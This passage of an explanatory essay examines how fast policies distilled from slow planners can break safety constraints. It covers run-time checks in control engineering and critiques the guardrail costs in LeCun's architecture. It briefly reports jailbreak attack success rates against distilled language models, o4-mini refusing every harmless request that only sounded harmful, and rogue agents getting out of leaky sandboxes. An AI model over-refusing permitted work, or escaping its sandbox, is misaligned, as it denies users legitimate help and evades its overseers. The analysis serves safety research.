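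A model can also learn to write the reasoning without acting on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on rule-based reasoning written by stronger ones. The students' unsafe answers often still contained the right kind of reasoning. When the students answered each harmful request eight times, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. The internal activations for unsafe answers were closer to those of the original model, before safety training. Choosing the answer whose activations differed most from those of the original model reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

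Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules and then tested whether they followed them. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, and the other three scored between 0.25 and 0.55. The score mostly measures how often a model refuses, so o4-mini's lead is weak evidence for training on reasons. All the violations came from one benchmark, where every scored type of rule predicted a refusal. o4-mini refused far more often than the other models, and in another benchmark it refused every harmless request that only sounded harmful. It also failed to state a usable rule for 29% of the categories.

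A written reason is another output that the student learns to copy, and nothing in the training forces the answer to depend on it. Written reasons do seem to help the student in situations unlike its training examples. Even with them, the developers can't change a rule by editing one line, because the student has stored the rules in its weights. They can put a new rule in the prompt, but Jin and colleagues got mixed results when they gave detailed rules to untrained models this way. PAIR attacks succeeded less often against Deepthought but more often against both Llama models they tested.

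### Checking a plan before carrying it out

A control engineer can test a student's plan against the constraint itself. Hose and colleagues train a network to output all $N$ actions of the planner's plan, with each action inside its permitted range. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Compute the network's plan for that state.
3. Simulate the plan with the planner's model. Test whether every predicted state obeys the constraints and whether the last one lies in the terminal set.
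4. If the plan passes, compare its cost with the cost of a plan stored from the previous step, and keep the cheaper of the two. If it fails, keep the stored plan.
5. Carry out the first action of the plan that was kept.
6. Remove that action from the plan, add one at the end that keeps the machine inside the terminal set, and store the result for the next step.

Suppose the cart is 4.4 m from the line at 4 m/s, and the current plan is to hold speed for a tenth of a second and then brake fully until it stops. After the first step, the cart is 4 m from the line and the rest of the stored plan is to brake fully. The network now proposes holding speed for another tenth of a second. In the simulation, doing that and then braking fully stops the cart 0.4 m past the line, so the algorithm discards the proposal and follows the stored plan, and the cart brakes.

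### Why a bad network cannot break the constraint

The proof uses the same shifted-plan argument that shows an ordinary planner is recursively feasible. It assumes that a legal plan is stored at the start. At each step, the algorithm follows either the stored plan or a new one that has just passed the test, so its action always comes from a legal plan. If the model is exact, the machine reaches the state the plan predicted, so the shifted plan is also legal and can serve as the fallback at the next step.

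This argument holds however far the network deviates from the planner, because the algorithm checks the plan that the machine will follow. If the network output random numbers, the test would reject nearly all its plans, and the machine would follow the original stored plan to the terminal set and stay there.

The comparison of costs in the fourth step ensures that the machine also reaches its target. Let $V_t$ be the cost of the plan followed at step $t$, and $\ell(x_t,u_t)$ the penalty for that step. With the usual conditions on the terminal cost, the stored plan for the next step costs at most $V_t - \ell(x_t,u_t)$, and the algorithm replaces it only with a plan that is no more expensive. Therefore

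$$
V_{t+1} \;\le\; V_t - \ell(x_t,u_t) .
$$

The cost never falls below zero, so the penalties over the whole run can't add up to more than $V_0$. They must shrink towards zero, and since the penalty grows with distance from the target, the machine must approach the target.

If the machine starts at rest, the first stored plan can be to stay at rest. An engineer who knows the starting state can also compute the first plan in advance with the slow planner. Otherwise, the network can control the machine without protection until one of its plans passes the test, and the guarantee begins then.

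### Results on a reactor and a quadcopter

Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter flying near a wall. They started each run from a random state in which the planner had a plan that met the constraints.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Planner solutions for training | 0.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Network plans that were legal in new test states | over 99% | 72% |
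| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| How often the stored plan was used | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Computing time per decision | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |

A legal plan at the start of a run doesn't guarantee that later plans will be legal. In one quadcopter run, every plan from the network passed the test for the first 0.6 seconds, but the next ones led into the wall. With the run-time check, the quadcopter followed its stored plan for three steps and avoided the wall, whereas without the check it crashed within about half a second.

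Frequent use of the stored plan is not necessarily a sign of danger. On the reactor, the algorithm used it almost half the time, but in 99.9% of those cases it did so because the network's plan failed to improve on the cost. Only 0.2% involved a predicted violation of a state limit. On the quadcopter, 72.5% involved such a violation, 2.6% a plan that missed the terminal set, and 40.6% a higher cost. (A plan could fail for more than one reason.)

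The check adds little computing time. Solving the full planning problem took about four orders of magnitude longer, and took more than a second for the quadcopter, which needs a decision every 0.1 s. Even a single iteration of the optimiser took about ten times as long as the network and the check together, and its result could still break the constraints.

If the network's error never exceeds the safety margin of the planner that supplied its training data, all its plans pass the test. A statistical certificate depends on the network staying within that margin, but with this test a larger error only makes the machine use the stored plan more often. This makes the method easier to apply to machines with many state variables, where it is hard to keep the error small everywhere.

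The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. On the wet track, a check that still simulates braking at 2 m/s² will accept a plan that takes the cart over the line. Hose and colleagues leave errors in the model to future work. An engineer who learns that the track is wet can correct the model without retraining the network, and the check will then reject plans that brake too late. But the stored plan was also based on the old braking rate, so it has to be replaced by one that stops the cart before the line on the wet track. If the cart is 6 m from the line and moving at 4 m/s, no such plan exists, because the cart now needs 8 m to stop.

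### Correcting a single action

Many policies output one action and not a whole plan, so there is nothing to simulate beyond the next step. A predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for reinforcement learning, supplies the rest of the plan itself. For a proposed action $\hat u$, a basic version of the filter solves

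$$
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \|u_0 - \hat u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the planner's constraints}
$$

and applies $u_0$. If some legal plan begins with the proposed action, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest action that does begin a legal plan. On the cart's braking curve, it would change 1.96 m/s² to 2. At 60 m from the line, it would change nothing, however badly the student was driving.

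Because the filter works with any policy, the student doesn't need to have learned from a planner. But the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is what the student was supposed to avoid. Hose and colleagues point out that the time needed to solve such a problem has no guaranteed upper limit. Engineers can train a second network to copy the filter, but then the machine's safety depends on how accurately that network copies it.

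Small errors in the model can also leave the machine in a state where the filter finds no legal plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Solving this problem steers the machine back to states where the original filter works. This suits a reactor that is slightly too hot, but a cart 0.15 m from the line and moving towards it at 1 m/s will cross the line before even the best possible recovery can bring it back.

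A control barrier function avoids planning ahead at run time. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may choose only actions for which

$$
\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha h ,
$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For the cart, take $h = d - v^2/4$, the distance to spare when braking fully. If the cart brakes at $b$, then $\dot h = v(b/2 - 1)$, and the condition becomes

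$$
b \;\ge\; 2 - \frac{2\alpha}{v}\left(d - \frac{v^2}{4}\right) .
$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 4 m/s, this requires no braking at 8 m from the line, at least 1 m/s² at 6 m, and the full 2 m/s² at 4 m. The controller can compute this minimum directly and use it whenever the student brakes less. A larger $\alpha$ lets the student drive closer to the line before the correction begins.

When there are several actions, finding the nearest permitted one is usually a small quadratic program, which is much easier to solve than a planning problem. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, use such a program to combine the safety condition with one that drives the machine to its goal. They also study what happens when the real machine differs from the model. If the machine ends up slightly outside the safe set, $h$ is negative,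 and the same inequality requires $h$ to rise. The cart can't meet that requirement, because it would have to brake at more than 2 m/s².

Finding $h$ is the difficult part. For the cart, $h = d - v^2/4$ works because it already describes the feasible set, but few nonlinear machines have such a formula. The simpler choice $h = d$ fails because $\dot h = -v$, which braking doesn't immediately change. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers extensions for constraints of this kind and for machines with limited actuators.

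### Stopping when the recordings do not settle the action

An engineer who has no formula for the constraint can still look for states where the recordings don't determine the right action. Selective imitation, a method from Goel and colleagues, compares policies that all fit the recordings and stops the student where they disagree. If the recordings end 60 m from the line, "always hold speed" and "brake at 4 m" both fit. The two policies choose the same action until the cart is 4 m from the line, so the method stops the student there.

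The method needs few policies for comparison. If $K$ of them and the expert's policy were all drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the expert's policy would be the first to differ from the student would be at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1% for $K = 99$. Goel and colleagues extend this result to any expert whose policy is among the candidates. The number of policies in each comparison set depends only on the accepted risk, not on the length of the run or the number of candidates. To choose the comparison policies, the method needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

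Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over after the stop, and they bound the cost of the whole run, including the expert's part. The student therefore can't gain by leaving the expert in a position it can't recover from. A planner with a hard constraint that takes over from the cart's student at 4 m can still brake in time.

This guarantee compares the student with the expert and involves no constraint. On the wet track, policies that all brake at 4 m agree with one another, so the method lets the student continue and cross the line. The method can also stop a student in a harmless state because the recordings didn't cover it.

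### The part of the planner that keeps running

The table compares what each method uses when the student is in control.

| Method | Model of the machine | Constraint | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whole plans | Simulates two plans at most | Tests every predicted state | The stored plan |
| Predictive safety filter | Searches over plans | Tests every predicted state | The nearest action with a legal plan |
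| Control barrier function | Predicts how $h$ changes | Built into $h$ | The nearest action that satisfies the inequality |
| Selective imitation | None | None | Stopping, or handing over to the expert |

Every method that guarantees the constraint needs a model, the constraint itself and a safe fallback, all of which come from the planner or have to be built separately. The student replaces the search for a good plan, but part of the planner still runs at every step. In Hose and colleagues' tests on the reactor, the network took about 1% of the computing time per decision, and the simulation took the rest.

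Some engineers still run the optimiser and use the student's plan as its first guess. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a system with 36 state variables on which this halved the computing time compared with starting from no guess. But an optimiser can normally start from its own previous plan, so the gain in ordinary operation is doubtful. In one study that Hose and colleagues cite, the network's guesses increased the average computing time.

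Keeping part of the planner as a run-time check also makes the student easier to replace. Unlike a statistical certificate, the check stays valid when an engineer retrains the network.

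## AI systems that plan with guardrail costs and then learn fast habits

Yann LeCun's design for future AI systems also pairs a slow planner with a fast policy that learns to copy it. LeCun claims the systems will be safe because the planner's objective contains safety terms, but the fast policy acts without evaluating those terms.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out the design in a position paper while he worked at Meta. Its main parts are:

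- a perception module, which turns sensor readings into a state
- a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action
- a cost module, which gives each state a number called its energy, higher for worse states
- an actor, which proposes actions
- a configurator, which adjusts the other parts to the task at hand

In the slow mode, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their energies. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total and repeats this until it has a good plan. LeCun notes that this is essentially MPC, except that the system learns its world model and part of its cost.

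The energy of a state $s$ is

$$
C(s) \;=\; \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) \;+\; \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s) .
$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which the designer writes and training cannot alter. LeCun wants it fixed so that the system cannot drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, these terms might penalise overheating or excessive force. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so the planner can account for what happens after its horizon.

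### Guardrails on the whole predicted path

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a later lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls the fixed safety terms guardrail objectives and defines them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final predicted state, but the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state. If the cart's target lies just before the line, a plan that crosses the line and reverses to the target has the lowest possible task cost, but it still incurs the guardrail cost for each state past the line.

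Large tasks need plans at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the coarse plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. A finer plan covers going down to the street and finding a taxi.

The slides describe the systems as controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that developers make large language models safe by fine-tuning them. The contrast has some merit, because fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour in situations like its training examples, whereas a planner scores every new plan against its guardrails, even in unfamiliar situations.

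A guardrail cost is weaker than a constraint because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. In the 2022 design, the formula of each safety term is immutable, but the configurator sets the term's weight $u_i$ for each task. A guardrail therefore also needs a weight that the configurator cannot lower, and the weight must be large enough that no gain on the task can outweigh the guardrail cost.

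### Turning plans into habits

Mode-2 takes a lot of computation, and in the 2022 design it relies on the system's only world model, which can serve only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds Mode-1, in which a policy module $A$ computes the action from the state in a single pass. Several such policies can run at once, each for its own set of tasks.

To train one, the system first plans in Mode-2 and obtains a best sequence of actions $\check a[0], \dots, \check a[T]$, along with the predicted states $s[0], \dots, s[T]$. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

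$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T} D\big(\check a[t],\, A(s[t])\big) ,
$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two actions. LeCun compares the result to a compiled program: the policy has absorbed the skill and "no longer requires careful planning".

This is close to behavior cloning, but the examples come from the whole plan instead of only its first action. That can help because a four-second plan made at 4 m/s and 10 m from the line already includes an example of braking fully at 4 m/s and 4 m from the line.

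Training on the later part of a plan can also teach the policy to do something the planner would never do. Suppose the planner looks only two seconds ahead. From 10 m away at 4 m/s, it can plan to hold speed throughout, because the plan ends 2 m before the line. The training data then includes the example "4 m/s, 2.4 m: hold speed", even though the cart can no longer stop from that state. The planner would have replanned by then and braked at 4 m. A critic could remove this flaw by giving such states a high cost, if it has learned that they lead to a crash.

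### LeCun and AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works at AMI Labs, which he helped found. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the company as a $1.03 billion bet against large language models. AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.

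LeCun's account of the planner has hardly changed. In *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) divides AI agents into two groups. System 1 agents, in which he includes those built on language models, map a state directly to an action and have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". System 2 agents, which include those of AMI Labs, search for actions with a world model. The planner still has guardrail costs at each predicted step. One diagram includes a box for action proposals, but the slides do not describe training a policy to act in the planner's place. They present the 2022 paper as the long-term vision, though, so Mode-1 may still be part of the plan.

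LeCun treats the safety of AI agents as an engineering problem. In October 2026, he blamed recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosures that should keep an agent away from other systems (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). He made the remark in Forlini's interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Later that month, he told an audience in Seoul that the incidents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risk (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, 2026, in Chinese).

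### Why the safety claim does not cover Mode-1

The case against extending "safe by design" to the fast policy has four premises:

1. A guardrail cost influences behaviour by changing the scores of candidate plans.
2. In Mode-1, the system compares no plans, and no cost affects its choice of action.
3. So if the policy respects a guardrail, it does so because of what it learned in training.
4. Training rewards the policy for matching the planner's actions, and a close match does not guarantee that the policy respects the guardrail.

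The guardrail therefore makes at most Mode-2 safe, and Mode-1's safety depends on training, as a fine-tuned language model's does.

The first two premises come almost directly from the 2022 paper. LeCun writes that Mode-1 uses neither the world model nor the cost. The cost module still computes the energy of the current state in Mode-1, but the system only stores the result in memory, where it can later help train the critic. The third premise follows from the first two as long as nothing outside the policy checks its actions.

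The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the evidence for it comes mostly from control engineering. The soft braker matched its planner closely but still hit the wall, and other students were trained on no examples in which the constraint was active. LeCun's use of whole plans makes the second problem rarer, but every example still lies on a path that the planner chose.

LeCun's own case against language models supports the argument. In the Harvard slides, he supposes that each piece of text a model produces has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course for good, so an answer of $n$ pieces has probability $(1-e)^n$ of being correct. For $e = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 37%. The same formula gives the chance that the student in the earlier ridge example never falls off in 1,000 steps. It assumes that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them, which is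 too pessimistic for many language models and many machines. But if it justifies distrust of agents that predict their next action without planning, that distrust should extend to a Mode-1 policy.

He also prefers objectives to fixed behaviours, because a system with an objective can adapt when changed conditions would make a fixed behaviour wrong. A policy trained to copy earlier plans is closer to a fixed behaviour. The configurator can adjust the policy to a task, but only in ways it was trained for.

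A Mode-1 policy may still never break a guardrail if it copies the planner well, with some margin to spare. But the planner's design doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to establish it for each policy.

### Letting the policy propose and the planner decide

One reply is that Mode-1 need not act on its own. LeCun also suggests using the policy to draft a plan, which Mode-2 then improves. The guardrails score the final plan, so if the planner's search is good enough, a poor draft only makes planning slower.

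In practice, the draft plan a planner starts from can also affect safety. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a planner that improves a draft plan step by step. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without entering hazards, and an episode ended at the first violation. The world model was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind LeCun advocates, which predicts an abstract summary of the next observation instead of every detail. With the same constraint and world model, 58% of episodes ended in a violation when the planner started only from its own previous plan, compared with 21% when it could also start from the result of a small random search.

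The search stopped at a plan near its starting point, even when a safer plan existed further away. If a Mode-1 policy always drafts the same risky kind of plan, such a planner could get stuck near those drafts, and mixing in some random ones would reduce that risk. The arrangement also defeats much of Mode-1's purpose, since the world model has to run for every decision again.

An option that needs less computation is to let the policy choose the action and check it before carrying it out. LeCun's Mode-1 already includes an optional step in which the world model predicts the next state, then improves by comparing the prediction with what happens. A designer could make the same prediction before the action and block the action if the guardrail cost is too high. That would also require a threshold and a safe fallback action, which a guardrail cost doesn't provide. Predicting one step ahead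 is also not enough for the cart, unless the guardrail measures stopping distance.

Younger's results suggest that a learned check can at least give useful warnings. The planner tests each plan against a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, with a safety margin. A violation followed within the planning horizon on about 0.04% of steps when the plan passed and about 3% of steps when it failed. Between 93% and 98% of violations came after a plan that failed the test. But the robot had no fallback, so it carried out the failed plans.

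### Habits for low-stakes skills

Another reply is to reserve Mode-1 for skills that can do little harm. People learn to type or tie their shoes in a similar way, without thinking about each movement. An office robot might use a policy to sort paper but return to planning before it picks up a knife.

This works where the skill is harmless in every state it can reach, but many skills are not. Holding speed, for example, is harmless 60 m from the wall and fatal at 4 m. The system then has to detect when the skill becomes dangerous and switch to Mode-2 early enough for the planner to help. In LeCun's design, the configurator would do this, and if it switched too late, the result would be the same crash that a policy causes by braking too late.

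Some of the most dangerous moments leave no time for planning. Younger's planner needs 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision, and a car at 30 m/s covers 12 to 21 m in that time. Designers will want to use a fast policy in those moments, but a rule that limits the fast policy to low-stakes situations would forbid it.

### What the planner itself can get wrong

Even if Mode-2 makes every decision, its guardrails work only as well as its predictions and costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) names the learned world model as the key difference from ordinary MPC. Guarantees for ordinary MPC assume a model that is exact or has a known error bound. A learned world model normally meets neither condition, so those guarantees do not carry over.

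Younger's planner treats safety as a constraint at every step, which is stricter than a guardrail cost, but a fifth of its episodes still ended in a violation. The share was about a quarter for two planners that rank random action sequences by whether they meet the same constraint, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Younger says the planner enforces safety "in the learned model rather than in the environment".

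Adding a margin reduced violations, as it does in control engineering, until the margin became too large for the available space. On the easier task, the violation rate fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of 0.5 m. On a task with more obstacles, it fell from 37% to 13% with margins of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the planner often couldn't find a plan that stayed that far from everything.

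A learned summary of the world can cause a less visible failure. A JEPA is designed to leave out details that are hard to predict or seem irrelevant, and the guardrail is computed only from what remains. If the summary leaves out whether the floor is wet, no guardrail on predicted states can account for it. Further training can also change what the numbers in the summary mean, while an immutable guardrail is still computed as if they had their old meaning.

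Critics of the 2022 paper have focused on the costs. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the design could lead to safe and kind AI only if someone solves the hard open problem of what to write into the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests terms that make other people's pain unpleasant to the system. A heat limit is easy to write as a function of a sensor reading, but nobody knows how to write such a function for another person's pain. A commenter in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* expects hard-coded costs like these to end in catastrophe if the system is capable enough, because it would satisfy the formula in ways its designers never intended. The commenter also asks whether the critic, the world model or the actor could develop goals of its own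 during training.

Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) is more positive about the separate modules, since people can inspect them one at a time. But Vendrov warns that the system's behaviour is hard to predict because it emerges from all the modules together. A fast policy loses much of the benefit of separate modules, because it mixes predictions and costs into a single set of weights where nobody can inspect them separately.

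These objections concern Mode-2, but a Mode-1 policy copies the planner's violations too and adds its own errors to them.

### Copying a planner that uses a learned world model

Researchers now train fast students from planners of this general kind. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou et al., 2026) uses a robot hand that turns a cube to a requested orientation. First, a person controlled the hand remotely and played with the cube for some minutes, without any goal, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate that play. The policy then collected hours of further data, which they used to train a world model. To reach a goal, the planner draws 1,024 short motions from the play policy, predicts the result of each, and carries out the first part of the one predicted to come closest.

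To train the student, He and colleagues paired each of 54,000 recorded states with 24 goals and had the planner choose a motion for each pair using only the world model. This produced 1.3 million training examples without moving the real hand. The student needs about 22 milliseconds per decision, which He and colleagues report is seven times faster than replanning. The table shows how often the cube came close enough to the goal in 128 simulated trials.

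| Allowed error | Planner | Student | Share of the planner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 rad (23°) | 72.7% | 40.6% | 56% |
| 0.6 rad (34°) | 91.4% | 72.7% | 80% |
| 0.8 rad (46°) | 96.1% | 86.7% | 90% |

The allowed error is a tolerance on the goal, not a safety limit. A trial could succeed even if the hand dropped the cube on the way, because the simulator put the cube back and continued the trial. He and colleagues do not report the drops. The table shows that copying reduced performance most where the task demanded the most precision. If that pattern holds for limits, copying would weaken a student's ability to respect a limit most when the planner works close to it. Success at a goal is only indirect evidence for this, because the hand has to reach a goal once but respect a limit at every step.

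The planner in this system has no guardrail cost. He and colleagues expect safe behaviour to come from the human play, so safety depends on imitation even before anyone distils the planner. The world model's errors are also large. On real recordings, its predictions of the cube's orientation were off by an average of 28° after 50 steps, more than the tightest tolerance in the table. The planner still got within that tolerance in 68.6% of trials on the real hand, and He and colleagues credit replanning with correcting such errors. Replanning helps less with a guardrail against dropping the cube, because the mistake is detected only after the cube has fallen.

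Another weakness is that the system may test the planned actions but not the actions the student takes after learning from them. In *Amortized Feedback Planning*, Huh (2026) starts from an existing policy and uses simulated futures to improve its actions in a sample of states. The method accepts a corrected action only if it lowers the estimated cost in a separate set of simulations, then fits a new policy to the accepted actions. Huh notes that this policy's actions may differ from the accepted ones, and the method does not repeat the test for states outside the sample. The tests concern cost, but the same problem would arise with a guardrail. The fitted policy could violate it even if every action in the training data had passed a guardrail test.

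### Keeping the world model in use

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller without having it copy a planner's or a person's actions. The controller proposes a plan of five blocks of actions. A fixed world model predicts the results, and the controller uses the predictions to revise the plan, three times in all. The loss measures how far the predicted states are from the goal. Training backpropagates this loss through the world model to update the controller.

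The world model still runs after training, but each decision takes 20 predicted transitions, compared with 45,000 for the search-based planner used as a baseline. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the controller succeeded in 94.5% of trials on average across eleven test draws, and in 98% in the best draw. It was between 3 and 49 times faster than the search-based planner across four simulated tasks.

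A designer could add a guardrail cost for every predicted state to the loss in this kind of training, much as control engineers penalize predicted violations. Bansal and colleagues did not do so. Their loss has one extra term, which discourages actions unlike those in the data because the world model may be wrong about them. The controller's last layer also restricts its actions to the permitted range. Neither feature keeps the machine out of unsafe states. Even with a guardrail cost in the loss, guaranteeing that the machine avoids them would require a test of the final plan and a fallback.

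Younger instead runs the full constrained search at every decision. This preserves the constraint as far as the world model can represent it, but it is slow. Younger did not train a faster student.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) advises designers to separate what a system learns from what is enforced. In LeCun's architecture, the world model, the critic and the fast policy would all be learned. The enforced part would need the limit, a test that no learned module can switch off, and a safe action for when the test fails. An immutable guardrail formula is a start, but the system doesn't enforce the limit if the formula only adds a number to a planner's score and the fast policy never uses that number.

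### Counting violations before and after copying

The recent systems do not show how much distillation weakens a guardrail in a learned world model. PlayPolicy has a planner and a student but no guardrail, and its results exclude the dropped cubes. LePlanner also has no guardrail. Younger counted violations only for planners.

Control engineers have compared planners with policies trained to copy them, using models the engineers wrote themselves. In quadcopter tests by Hose and colleagues and robot-arm tests by Marquez Julbe and colleagues, the trained policies broke limits that their planners could keep. Copying can therefore add violations, but these tests may not predict how many it would add in a system like LeCun's, whose planner would also violate limits.

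A useful experiment would run the planner and the student from the same starting states and sort the violations by cause. If the planner predicted a violation and accepted the penalty, the guardrail needs more weight. If the world model wrongly predicted a safe outcome, the system needs a better model or a wider margin. Only the violations that the student adds to these come from the copying. For the robot hand, counting how often each controller drops the cube would be a good first step.
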